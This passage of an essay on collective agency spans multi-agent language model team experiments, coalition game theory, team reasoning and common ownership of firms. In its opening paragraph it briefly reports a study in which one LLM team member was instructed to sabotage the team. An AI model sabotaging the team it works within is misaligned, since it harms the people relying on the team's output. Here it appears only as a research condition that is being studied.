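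In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four language models discussed questions for four rounds and then took a majority vote. On standard AI benchmarks, teams that included models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member. They did badly even when told which member had the most expertise, whereas human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. In the transcripts, the models looked for a middle position between the expert and everyone else. The problem was worse in larger teams, but compromising also protected teams from a member instructed to sabotage them.

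These results measure how well a team performs, not whether it behaves as one agent. A committee can be a consistent agent and still make poor decisions. In the pollution simulation, countries that took the middle vote were easy to predict as single agents, so a team that always compromises might be too. A team that deferred to a different expert on every question would probably get more answers right, but its views might be less consistent with each other.

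In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measures unity more directly. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or what the others guessed, and after each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles, but they can't discuss who does what. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which every agent had a made-up personality, and 200 in which the agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the others might do.

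Riedl looks for *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. For example, if Ada and Ben each toss a coin, neither coin gives any clue to whether the two match, but both together settle it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that nobody should call a group's behaviour emergent unless it has synergy of this kind about something that matters to the task. One of Riedl's measures is

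I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

V is the group's error, X₁ is the first agent's guess, and so on, and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. The score is positive if the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess gives separately.

On average the score was above zero under all three sets of instructions, but the evidence for any particular group is weak. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, fewer than expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups. According to Riedl and Rosas, the score can also be negative for a group that has synergy if the members' guesses carry a lot of the same information.

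Riedl also examined all 120 possible sets of three agents within each group of ten. Each agent belongs to 36 of these sets, so this is one of the few measurements of overlapping sets of agents. With the plain instructions or with personalities alone, three agents' guesses were almost no help in predicting the group's next error. When the agents also had to think about one another, the guesses predicted the error clearly better, but all three agents' guesses together did no better than those of the best two. Riedl concludes that the agents were aligning with the feedback they all received, without forming tighter alliances of three.

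Telling the agents to think about others also led them to settle into more distinct roles. Some consistently guessed high and others low, and they often gave reasons that suited their invented lives, such as one agent's experience of corralling cattle. Riedl describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units, which is a strong description given that they weren't significantly better than the others at hitting the target. Groups did better when their members both worked toward the same goal and contributed different things, but neither was enough alone. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the sum from swinging. All of these models are now several generations old.

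Synergy is also not enough to show that a group is an agent. Riedl points out that structure of this kind turns up in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. The measures are based on the groups' observed behaviour, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues' test depends on what the groups would do after an intervention. An experimenter could come closer to that test by changing the rules halfway through, for example by counting one agent's guess twice, and seeing whether the others compensated.

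Riedl's groups had no members in common, but a researcher could easily run the game with two groups that share an agent. If the shared agent made a separate guess for each group, it would have one decision for each role. If a single guess counted toward both sums, the groups would share a decision, which the causal framework can't represent in one model. Both groups might still reach their targets, because the other nine agents in each could adjust to the shared agent's guess. But neither group could change that guess without changing the other group's sum.

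## Game theory when coalitions share members

When two groups share a member who makes one choice for both, each group's result depends on the other's. Game theory is the standard mathematical theory of results that depend on several agents' choices. A game form specifies the players, the strategies open to each player, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. It becomes a game once each player has a payoff for every outcome (Gold and Sugden, 2007, *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*).

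A game needs a list of players, but game theory has no rule for choosing them. In Ada's town, one could list Ada, Ben and Omar, or the union and the council. One can't list all five, because once the three people have chosen, the two groups have nothing left to choose. Listing only the two groups allows impossible combinations of strategies, as in the causal models. Some economists treat groups as the players. Zeidel (2023), working with Jeongbin Kim and Thomas Palfrey, developed a framework in which every player is a team and all of a team's members receive the same payoff. This framework doesn't fit Ada's case without changes, because her two teams can receive different payoffs.

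Game theorists and logicians have several ways to bring groups into a game. In some, a coalition is just a set of people who could act together, and in others it has a goal of its own. Swarup cites no game theory when he says that existing theories can't handle overlapping groups.

### Deals that somebody can always upset

One branch of game theory starts with what each coalition could earn. A function v gives every possible coalition S a number v(S), which is the most its members could earn together and then divide as they like. If xᵢ is what person i receives under an agreement, the agreement is in the *core* when, for every coalition S,

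the sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S).

If some coalition receives less than it could earn, its members can walk out and all end up better off.

Suppose the union gives Ada, Ben and Carla £1,000 to divide among their wards, and lets any two of them decide how. Any pair is then worth £1,000, as are all three together, and a person alone is worth nothing. Ada and Ben agree to take £500 each. Carla, who would get nothing, offers Ben £600 and keeps £400. Ada then offers Carla £500, which leaves Ben with nothing. An equal three-way split is also unstable, because any two of them can exclude the other and take £500 each instead of about £333.

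No other division works either. If the three receive a, b and c, an agreement in the core has to satisfy

a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the three would need at least 3/2 between them, but they have only 1.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general condition in the 1960s. Each coalition gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights of each person's coalitions add up to 1. The core contains at least one agreement if and only if, for every such choice of weights, the weighted sum of the coalitions' values is no more than everyone can earn together. In this case we can give each pair a weight of one half. Everyone belongs to two pairs, so each person's weights add up to 1, but the weighted sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. We can think of the weights as working time. If each person could spend half her time in each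 of her two pairs, and a half-time pair earned half as much, the three would earn 3/2 in total.

The agreements fail because the possible coalitions overlap. Any two pairs share a member, so the person left out can always offer someone in the current pair a better deal. If Ada and Ben were the only pair who could decide, any division of the whole sum between them would be stable. Suppose instead that Ada and Carla aren't speaking to each other, so the possible pairs are Ada with Ben and Ben with Carla. The only stable division then gives everything to Ben, because he is the only person in both pairs. If Ada got anything, Ben and Carla would have less than 1 between them and could do better without her. The same reasoning rules out a share for Carla.

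Coalitions can overlap without leaving the core empty. If the three could earn 3/2 by acting together, they could take a half each and no pair would gain by leaving. Even when the core is empty, Ada, Ben and Carla might end the haggling by agreeing that the first vote is final, or by letting Carla chair the meeting and decide what they vote on. The function v leaves out such rules, though they are part of what makes a committee more than three people with votes.

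The core treats a coalition only as a set of agents. A coalition has a value but no preferences, and it breaks an agreement only when every member would gain by breaking it. The core alone can't explain why a union might honour a deal that all its negotiators privately want to drop.

### Members who divide their time

In the majority game, any two people can form a pair, but once Ada and Ben have made their deal, Ben can't also pair with Carla. Most of this branch of game theory assumes that the coalitions people form have no members in common. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) drops this assumption. In its model, each person has one unit of some resource, such as time or money, and can divide it among several coalitions. A *partial coalition* is a list of each person's contribution. For example, (1, 1/2, 0) is a coalition to which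 Ada gives all her time, Ben half of his, and Carla none.

A *coalition structure* is then a finite list of partial coalitions in which nobody gives more than she has. If there are k coalitions and rᵢʲ is the share of her time that person i gives to coalition j, this means that

rᵢ¹ + rᵢ² + … + rᵢᵏ ≤ 1 for every person i.

Each coalition divides its earnings among the people who contributed to it, and nobody else gets a share.

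One of their examples has three agents with 2 units of resource each, and tasks that need 3 units and pay 1. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla each have two free days, and a clinic pays £1,000 for any training course, which takes three days to prepare. If nobody can split their time, two of them can prepare one course, but the third can't prepare another alone. Two or three people together can therefore earn £1,000, and one person alone earns nothing. This is the majority game again, so no agreement is stable.

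If Ben spends one day on a course with Ada and the other on a course with Carla, the three prepare two courses and earn 2. Everyone gets 2/3 if Ada and Carla each take 2/3 from their own course and Ben takes 1/3 from both. Any two of them then receive 4/3 together. No pair has a reason to leave, because their four days would be enough for only one course, which earns 1. This agreement is stable because Ben can belong to two coalitions at once. When each person could join only one, the game had no stable agreement, because the coalitions that could form shared members.

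A new difficulty arises when someone leaves one coalition but wants to stay in another. Chalkiadakis and colleagues illustrate it with two construction companies. Company 1 has 4 units of resource, say building crews, and company 2 has 6. A large job needs 5 crews and pays 15, and a small one needs 4 and pays 10. The companies run two projects together, A and B, both as large jobs. Each company earns 15 in total under each of the three deals below. The last three columns show whether company 2 would gain by breaking the deal, depending on how company 1 would react.

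| Crews from companies 1 and 2 | Payments to companies 1 and 2 | Company 1 ends both projects | Company 1 ends only a project that company 2 has changed | Company 1 accepts a smaller job if its own pay is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 and 4; B: 3 and 2 | A: 7 and 8; B: 8 and 7 | No | Yes, gets 17 | Yes, gets 17 |
| A: 2 and 3; B: 2 and 3 | A: 3 and 12; B: 12 and 3 | No | No | Yes, gets 17 |
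| A: 2 and 3; B: 2 and 3 | A: 7 and 8; B: 8 and 7 | No | No | No |

Under the first deal, company 2 could move its four crews from project A to a small job of its own that pays 10. If company 1 continues project B, company 2 still gets 7 from it and makes 17 in total. If company 1 retaliates by ending project B too, the best company 2 can do with its own six crews is one large job for 15, which is no improvement on the deal.

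Under the second deal, leaving one project frees only three crews, too few for any job. But if company 1 is easygoing, company 2 can leave two crews on project A and turn it into a small job that pays 10. Company 1 still gets its 3, and company 2 keeps 7. Company 2 also abandons project B and uses its other four crews for a small job worth 10, which again brings its total to 17. The third deal survives even this move, because company 1 is owed 7 from project A, so company 2 would end up with only 3 + 10 = 13.

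Chalkiadakis and colleagues call the corresponding sets of stable agreements the conservative, refined and optimistic core. The names describe how someone thinking of leaving expects her partners to respond. The more forgiving she expects them to be, the more tempting it is to leave and the fewer agreements are stable. Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agreement is in the conservative core exactly when every set of people receives at least as much as it could earn by itself, using whatever overlapping coalitions its members can form. Any such agreement also maximises everyone's combined earnings.

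The conservative core looks less plausible for a case like Ada's. Company 1 can retaliate on project B because it is a partner there too. But if Ada spends less time on the union's campaign than she promised, Ben can't throw her off the council. The councillors would have to punish her for something that didn't harm them and that they may never hear about. So agreements are probably less secure when two groups share only a few members than when the same partners meet in both.

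The model also suits some kinds of membership better than others. Ada can divide her Saturdays between the union and the council, but she either tells Ben about the closed session or she doesn't. Knowledge also isn't used up the way time is. She can use what she knows about the grant in one group and still have all of it to use in the other. Although members can now be in several coalitions at once, a coalition is still only a list of contributions with a value attached, and has no beliefs or goals.

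### What coalitions can bring about

Coalition logic, which the logician Marc Pauly developed, leaves out payoffs and describes only what each coalition could bring about. *Beyond Ability* (2026) restates its basic definitions. A coalition is any subset of the agents, and the formula ⟨C⟩φ means that coalition C can ensure φ. In a game, this means that C's members have some joint choice that makes φ true whatever everybody else does. Among the basic principles is one about adding powers together:

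(⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), provided that C and D share no members.

For example, if Ada and Ben can ensure that the nurses vote on a strike, and Omar can ensure that the council meets on Monday, the three of them can ensure both. Ada and Ben make their choice, Omar makes his, and each choice works regardless of the other.

The principle fails without the condition. Suppose Ada, Ben and Omar sit on a panel that decides by majority whether to close a clinic. Ada and Ben can close it by both voting yes, and Ada and Omar can keep it open by both voting no. If the powers of these two pairs added up, the three people together could ensure that the clinic both closes and stays open. They can't, because Ada would have to vote both yes and no. *Value Coalition Logic* (2026) has the same condition in a version where coalitions guarantee the values of variables, such as the size of a pay rise.

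The principle also implies that two coalitions with no members in common can't have contradictory powers. If Ada and Ben can close the clinic whatever Omar does, then Omar can't guarantee that it stays open. Overlapping coalitions can have contradictory powers, in which case the shared members decide which one is used. Overlapping coalitions can still combine their powers when both plans need the same action from each shared member. For example, the union and the council can do so if both plans need Ada, who belongs to both, to vote yes.

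Nothing in this logic makes a coalition an agent. Strangers on a street count as a coalition even if they have never spoken. A coalition can ensure whatever its members could achieve if they all cooperated, which may be very different from what a real group with the same members would manage. In coalition logic, for instance, adding a person never weakens a coalition, because the others can still do whatever they could do before. But a committee that gives a new member a veto may get much less done. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) adds formulas for what groups know, which brings coalitions closer to List's conditions for agency, although they still lack goals.

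### Asking what "we" should do

A different approach changes how the players reason. Ada and Ben's choice between a strike and a ban on overtime is a Hi-Lo game. The first number in each cell is Ada's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben backs the strike | Ben backs the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ada backs the strike | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ada backs the ban | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that both should back the strike. People have no trouble with such games in practice, and Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose the better option. But standard game theory doesn't yield this answer. A rational player does whatever is best for her given what she expects the other to do. If Ada expects Ben to back the strike, she should back it too, but the same is true of the ban. Knowing that Ben is rational doesn't help her, since his choice depends on what he expects her to do.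 *Team Reasoning* mentions a third equilibrium in a note, where each backs the strike with probability 1/3. They would then get 2/3 each on average, which is worse than if both backed the ban.

If Ada expects Ben to choose at random, she gets the right answer, because the strike is then worth 1 to her on average and the ban 1/2. But assuming that Ben isn't thinking is an odd way to explain how two sensible people solve such an easy problem.

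The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed instead that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" Somebody who reasons as part of a team works out which combination of everyone's actions would be best for the team, then does her part in it. Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument:

1. We are the members of the group S.
2. Each of us identifies with S, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
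3. Each of us wants the group's payoff, U, to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.
5. So each of us should do her part in A.

The premises must be common knowledge in the group. In this game, U can be the payoff that Ada and Ben both receive, and A is the combination in which both back the strike. If S has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning, so this theory extends the usual theory without contradicting it.

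For the same reason, behaviour alone may not show whether a team is at work. Ada and Ben would also both back the strike if each thought only of themselves and expected the other to choose at random. Gold and Sugden argue that this distinction is hard to draw in theories of shared intention, which cover the intentions people end up with but not the reasoning that led to them. They imagine two people who want the same resource, where the first grabs it because he expects the second to back down, and the second backs down because she expects the first to fight. Their intentions fit together, so Bratman's basic conditions seem to count this as a shared intention. Bratman excludes such cases by requiring some willingness to help, but Gold and Sugden complain that he describes this requirement only informally.

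Team reasoning comes closest of the tools so far to treating a coalition as an agent, since the team has an objective and its members choose actions to promote it. However, Gold and Sugden make no claim about what groups really are. Two strangers who push a car together can reason as a team, although they lack the lasting, consistent judgments that Pettit and Rovane require of an agent. *What Is Team Reasoning?* reports Sugden's view that a team exists to the extent that its members see themselves as belonging to it.

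The theory is also less informative when people's interests differ. Theories of this kind need a rule for choosing U, and *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that a suitable U can justify any Pareto-optimal combination of actions. Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014) reports that Sugden would allow only objectives that benefit every member. Bacharach expected people usually to adopt fair objectives, but treated this as a hypothesis to test. He wanted his theory to cover members of nationalist movements who die for the cause.

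### Members who may not identify with the team

Bacharach also wanted to explain why people disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Gold and Sugden report that when people play it once for money with an anonymous partner, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. Bacharach's explanation is that some people see the game as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me". A team reasoner therefore has to allow for the chance that her partner sees it differently.

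Suppose Ada and Ben each independently identify with the union with probability ω. Anyone who doesn't identify with it backs the ban out of habit. The team needs a plan for whoever does.

| Plan for those who identify | Both identify: ω² | Only one does: 2ω(1 − ω) | Neither does: (1 − ω)² | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back the strike | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2ω² + (1 − ω)² |
| Back the ban | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

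The strike is the better plan when 2ω² + (1 − ω)² > 1, which simplifies to ω > 2/3. A plan in which only one of them backs the strike is never best. The strike is worth 1.63 at ω = 0.9 but 0.75 at ω = 0.5. A team that can't count on its members should therefore choose the less ambitious option, even if everyone agrees that the other would be better.

In other games, cooperating is worthwhile even with an unreliable partner. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, use themselves as an example. If both work hard they get 3 each, and if both do the minimum they get 1 each. If only one works hard, he gets 0 and the other gets 4. The team's payoff is the average, and each identifies with the team with probability 1/3. If only those who identify with the team work hard, the team's expected payoff is (4/9) × 1 + (4/9) × 2 + (1/9) × 3, or about 1.67, compared with 1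 if nobody works hard. Cooperating is worthwhile here because one person working hard alone still raises the average from 1 to 2, whereas a strike that only Ada backs achieves nothing.

But the one who works hard alone ends up with nothing, while his partner gets 4. Sugden thinks team reasoning shouldn't expose people to this. Gold explains that Sugden's team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe the others will do theirs. In Bacharach's theory, a person identifies with a team through a psychological process she doesn't choose. In Sugden's, she has to decide that she endorses team reasoning, and then needs assurance that the others have done so too. That assurance can come from public commitments or long experience of how people behave.

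*Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) reports two studies of games in which players have the same interests but can't communicate. The studies provide some evidence that identifying with a group is related to how well people coordinate.

### A person with two teams

Ada could identify with the union or with the council. Bacharach's (1999) theory allows for this by assigning a probability to each team that a person might reason for. As Pacuit and Roy present the theory, a team can be any subset of the players, so teams can overlap. Each team has its own payoff and a plan for its members. On any occasion, each person acts for exactly one of her teams and follows that team's plan. The plans are in equilibrium if no team could do better on average by changing only its own plan.

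For example, suppose the union and the council both want Ada on Saturday. Ben can organise a march, which is worth 3 to the union if Ada leads it and 0 if she doesn't, or hand out leaflets, which is worth 1 either way. Omar can organise a public debate, which is worth 3 to the council with Ada and 0 without her, or run a stall, which is worth 1 either way. Ben always acts for the union and Omar for the council. Ada acts for the union with probability q and otherwise for the council.

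The march is worth 3q on average, so the union should plan it if q is more than 1/3. The debate is worth 3(1 − q), so the council should plan it if q is less than 2/3. Between these values, both groups plan an event that needs Ada. At q = 1/2, each event is worth 1.5 on average, and neither group can do better by changing only its own plan. But one of the events is certain to fail, so the two groups get 3 between them every Saturday. If Ada told Ben and Omar beforehand where she was going, one group would get 3 and the other 1.

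The theory treats the union and the council as players with separate goals, even though Ada belongs to both. It avoids impossible combinations of strategies by having her act for only one group at a time. Hofmeyr and Ross, in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, likewise describe teams as groups with which people identify temporarily. This works well for Saturdays, when Ada has to be in one place or the other. It is less natural for a vote she casts with both groups in mind, since the theory would have to describe her as acting for one and helping the other only incidentally.

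The theory also takes q as given, so Ben can use it to decide whether to plan a march, but Ada can't use it to decide which group to act for. Gold and Sugden think no theory of this kind could help her with that, because reasoning about how to reach a goal has to start from somebody's goal, and a person can't reason in this way for two different agents at once. They accept that Ada may feel pulled in both directions, but compare her to someone who can't decide what she wants, and working out the best means won't help either of them.

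Some philosophers have looked for other grounds for choosing. As Gold and Sugden describe their views, Susan Hurley proposes that people should first set goals that belong to no particular agent, then ask which possible team would best serve them. Elizabeth Anderson holds that morality requires people to reconcile their various identities by identifying with a community that includes them all, though she admits she can't show that rationality requires it. Ada might start by identifying with the whole town. The town would want her to announce her plans early, so that either Ben or Omar could prepare something that didn't need her. But Ada would then be reasoning for a third team that contains the other two, and this team would still have to choose between the march and the debate.

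## Groups that are allies and rivals at once

Shared members change how two groups deal with each other even when the groups aren't competing for those members' time. Because most of the hospital's nurses belong to the union, the union has a stake in the hospital and would lose much of its income if the hospital closed. Shared members also carry information between the groups. When Ada bargains, she still knows what she heard in council meetings, whether or not she mentions it. And when a decision helps one of her groups at the other's expense, she has a conflict of interest.

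A union's stake in a hospital is hard to measure. Companies are easier to study because each shareholder owns an exact fraction of the company. Many large investors own shares in competing firms, and economists have tried to estimate how much this reduces competition.

### What a rival's profit is worth

Suppose two bus companies, Red and Blue, both run between the town and the coast. A pension fund owns 20 per cent of each. Each company also has a different founder, who owns another 20 per cent of it. The rest belongs to thousands of small shareholders, who each own shares in only one company.

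Economists usually assume that a firm maximises its own profit. Red's founder would want that, but the pension fund wouldn't, because it loses money on its Blue shares whenever Red takes passengers from Blue. One way for Red's managers to deal with this disagreement is to maximise a weighted sum of what their shareholders earn. If shareholder i owns a fraction bᵢ of Red and rᵢ of Blue, she earns

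bᵢ × (Red's profit) + rᵢ × (Blue's profit).

Let γᵢ be the weight that Red's managers give to her interests, which measures her control over Red. Adding up everyone's earnings with these weights, and dividing by the total weight on Red's own profit, shows that the managers maximise

(Red's profit) + κ × (Blue's profit), where

κ = (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … + γₙrₙ) / (γ₁b₁ + γ₂b₂ + … + γₙbₙ).

κ is how much Red values a pound of Blue's profit compared with a pound of its own. The companies are ordinary rivals if κ is 0, and if it is 1, Red treats Blue as a merged company would treat one of its divisions. The formula comes from O'Brien and Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). The idea of a firm that maximises its shareholders' combined earnings goes back to Julio Rotemberg in 1984.

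Suppose control follows ownership, so that γᵢ equals bᵢ. Only the pension fund owns part of both companies, so the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bottom is 0.04 for the fund plus 0.04 for Red's founder. The small shareholders hardly affect it, because each one's holding and weight are both tiny. If 60,000 people each own a thousandth of one per cent, together they add 0.000006. So κ = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, although 80 per cent of Red belongs to people who own none of Blue.

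Now suppose raising its fares would cost Red £100,000 in lost passengers but earn Blue £300,000. Red's managers give Blue's gain a weight of 0.5, so they count this as a gain of £50,000 and raise the fares. The pension fund makes £40,000. Red's other shareholders lose £80,000 between them, and the passengers of both companies may pay more.

In this model Red is still an agent with a single consistent goal, which is a weighted sum of its members' payoffs, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. That goal includes Blue's success only because the two companies share an owner. But the model assumes that each firm is a maximiser, so it can't be evidence that firms are agents.

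### Whose interests the managers serve

Most of the disagreement about this theory concerns γ. According to *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2020), the assumption that managers maximise some weighted average of their investors' returns can fit almost any account of how companies make decisions. The result depends on the weights chosen, and research on corporate governance gives little help in choosing them. For the buses, κ could be anything from 0 to 1.

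| Whose interests Red's managers serve | κ |
|---|---|
| Only the founder's | 0 |
| Every shareholder's equally, however few shares each has | 0.2 |
| Each shareholder's in proportion to the shares they own | 0.5 |
| Only the pension fund's | 1 |

Researchers usually assume proportional control because most large American companies give each share one vote. However, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson warn in *Common Ownership in America* that they know of no voting model that leads to this assumption. If Red's shareholders voted on the fare rise and each voted in their own interest, the pension fund would lose by 80 per cent to 20. Proportional control makes sense only if the small shareholders mostly don't vote, or if managers listen more to large investors for some other reason.

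The weights can also differ in each direction. Suppose Red's founder sells her shares to thousands of small investors. The pension fund is now Red's only large shareholder, so it has more influence even though it has bought no shares, and Red's weight on Blue's profit rises to 0.04/0.04 = 1. Blue still has its founder, so its weight on Red's profit stays at 0.5. Backus and colleagues find that between a third and a half of the variation in weights among large American firms comes from differences in how concentrated their investors are, and the rest from how much the firms' investors overlap.

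A weight can exceed 1. If the pension fund then doubled its stake in Blue to 40 per cent, Red's weight on Blue's profit would be (0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 2. Red would value Blue's profits more than its own and would give Blue money if it could, at the expense of Red's small shareholders. Economists call such a transfer *tunnelling*, and had mostly looked for it in firms with a single controlling owner.

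### More owners in common

Backus and colleagues calculated these weights for pairs of firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1980 to 2017. Assuming proportional control, they found that the average weight rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7.

Backus and colleagues conclude that the average weight rose mainly because of the spread of index investing, in which investors buy a little of every company in the market. When many investors do this, any two companies end up with similar owners. Public debate has focused on the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which invest other people's money. Together they held about 6 per cent of the average S&P 500 firm in 2000 and 21 per cent by the end of 2017, but the average weight had already reached 0.5 by 1999, before this increase.

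They also calculated what the average weight would have been in 2017 under different arrangements. Splitting BlackRock and Vanguard into two firms each, with identical holdings, would have lowered it only from about 0.70 to 0.62, because the new firms would still have owned shares in all the same companies. If companies had ignored BlackRock and Vanguard altogether, it would have been about 0.46.

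Firms would have these weights if the theory were true, but Backus and colleagues doubt that firms behave this way. Taken literally, the theory implies that more than a tenth of S&P 500 firms were tunnelling by 2017, which they find implausible. They also simulated a market with eight equal firms and let the weights rise as they had in the data. Prices rose from 1.21 to 1.56 times cost, similar to the rise that other economists had measured across the American economy. But the measured rise had largely started in the 1980s, while most of the simulated rise came after 2010. Prices rose much less when one of the eight firms had an owner with no stake in the others.

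An investor's incentives may weaken as they pass from the people whose money is invested, through the asset manager, to whoever sets the prices. The person who runs Red's ticket office, for example, may not know who owns Blue.

### The dispute about air fares

The most famous evidence for the theory comes from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared changes in ticket prices with changes in common ownership on the same routes. They needed a measure of how concentrated each route was. The standard one adds up the squares of the airlines' market shares, so a route that two airlines share equally scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a monopoly scores 1. To include common ownership, one adds

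κ × (first airline's share) × (second airline's share)

for each airline's weight on each of the others. If both airlines on our route have a weight of 0.5, this adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The route now scores 0.75, halfway between two independent airlines and a monopoly.

Azar and colleagues found that counting common ownership raised measured airline concentration by ten times the increase that American regulators presume likely to give firms more power over prices. Fares rose on routes where common ownership rose. The two might have risen together for some other reason, so the researchers also studied BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. The deal brought more of some airlines' shares under the same ownership, and fares on particular routes are unlikely to have motivated it. According to IESE Insight, a publication of the business school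 where Azar works, the purchase raised fares on certain routes by 10 to 12 per cent.

In *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) recalls that the working paper she and her co-authors posted in 2014 was potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership reduces competition. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reports that the findings led legal scholars and policymakers to pressure antitrust authorities.

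Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed air fares in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the link between the measure and ticket prices came from the market shares used in the measure, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. On our route, if one airline's market share grows from 50 to 80 per cent, the added term falls from 0.25 to 0.16 even if nobody buys or sells airline stock. Fares and market shares affect each other, and a new competitor or a change in demand can affect both. So the measure can move with fares even if ownership makes no difference.

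Backus and colleagues also point out that the measure comes from a model in which firms choose how much to sell. If firms choose prices instead, comparing prices with the measure can make common ownership appear to raise or lower prices when it has no effect on them.

The study of BlackRock's purchase is less exposed to these objections because it uses a change in ownership with an outside cause. But researchers still need market shares to work out which routes the purchase should have affected most. The airline evidence therefore doesn't establish that common ownership raises fares, but it doesn't rule out that owners have some influence.

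Azar has since found a more complicated pattern. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) distinguishes investors' stakes in several airlines from their stakes in other industries. An investor who owns shares in two airlines may want higher fares, but one who also owns shares in hotels may want lower fares, because cheap flights bring guests. In the paper's data, fares rose with common ownership within the airline industry and fell with common ownership across industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares. These are still associations, but they fit the idea that a shared owner can make two firms rivals or allies depending on what else it owns.

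### Mines, refineries and batteries

Lithium producers can be each other's customers as well as rivals, whereas most economists studying airlines have looked at firms that sell the same thing. Many lithium producers also have owners in common. Irizawa (2026), in *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, reports that 85 per cent of the world's mined lithium in 2024 came from sites with several owners, or with an owner that also had a stake in another site.

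Shared ownership gives these firms conflicting incentives. A refinery with a stake in a mine gets back some of what it pays for ore, so it can afford to refine more. But the mine's owners may not want to sell ore to refineries that compete with theirs, and refineries with owners in common have a reason to produce less and keep the price up. Some producers extract lithium from salty underground water instead of ore, and they compete with the refineries that use ore.

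Irizawa modelled the industry using the formula for κ, with control in proportion to ownership, and asked what would happen if Chinese investors had to sell their stakes in foreign producers to local owners. Refineries would buy about 21 per cent more ore on the open market, but the world's lithium output would rise by only 0.06 per cent. The refineries would lose their discount and produce less, while a producer that extracts lithium from salt water would no longer have a reason to limit its output to benefit them.

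The result depends a good deal on whether the model treats the Chinese owners as many agents or as one. If their refining interests are pooled, the same sale raises lithium output by 2.22 per cent and reduces purchases of ore on the open market. Irizawa includes this version because China's government might encourage its firms to coordinate, but the model doesn't test whether they do. It also assumes the formula rather than testing it.

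Firms can share a decision-maker without sharing an owner. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines large batteries in an electricity market, where some batteries owned by different companies use the same provider's algorithm to make their bids. An owner that cares only about its own profit should bid without regard to the effect on other companies' batteries. But the bids were more consistent with batteries that use the same provider maximising their joint profit. In the informative cases, 83 per cent of the benefit to other batteries with the same provider went to batteries with a different owner. The same test found no joint profit maximisation in a separate market for services that keep the grid stable.

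This is closer to evidence about agency than the airline studies are, because it compares the predictions of a model that treats each owner as an agent with those of a model that treats the provider's batteries as a single agent. An interpretivist could take the better fit as a reason to ascribe a goal to the whole set. In the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, one would also want to know how an intervention, such as moving one battery to a different provider, changes the bids. If the provider's batteries form an agent in one market, the result for the other market suggests that they don't form one for every purpose.

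### Information and votes on both sides

Owners can pass on information as well as incentives. *The effect of investor-driven information diffusion on excess comovement* (2026) treats shared institutional owners as an information network, because they learn private information by monitoring companies and may pass it on to others they own. The study measures the connection between two firms by adding up the percentages of each firm that their shared investors own. Our pension fund's stakes in Red and Blue would give the pair a score of 40.

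This score measures the opportunity to share information, not whether anyone has shared it. According to the study, large investors also tend to buy and sell several of their holdings at once. Two share prices might move together because the pension fund has sold both, even if it never told Red anything about Blue. Similarly, counting the people who belong to both the union and the council doesn't show how many of them talk about closed sessions.

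Conflicts of interest are easier to observe when investors vote. Backus and colleagues cite Gregor Matvos and Michael Ostrovsky, who found that institutional investors vote for mergers that seem to reduce the value of their shares in the buyer when they also own shares in the target, the company being bought. Suppose a merger costs the buyer's shareholders £100 million and earns the target's shareholders £80 million. A fund that owns 2 per cent of the buyer and 5 per cent of the target loses £2 million on the first holding and gains £4 million on the second, so it votes for the merger. This is like Ada's vote on the union's premises for the council's sake, except that the fund doesn't need to lie about what it believes.

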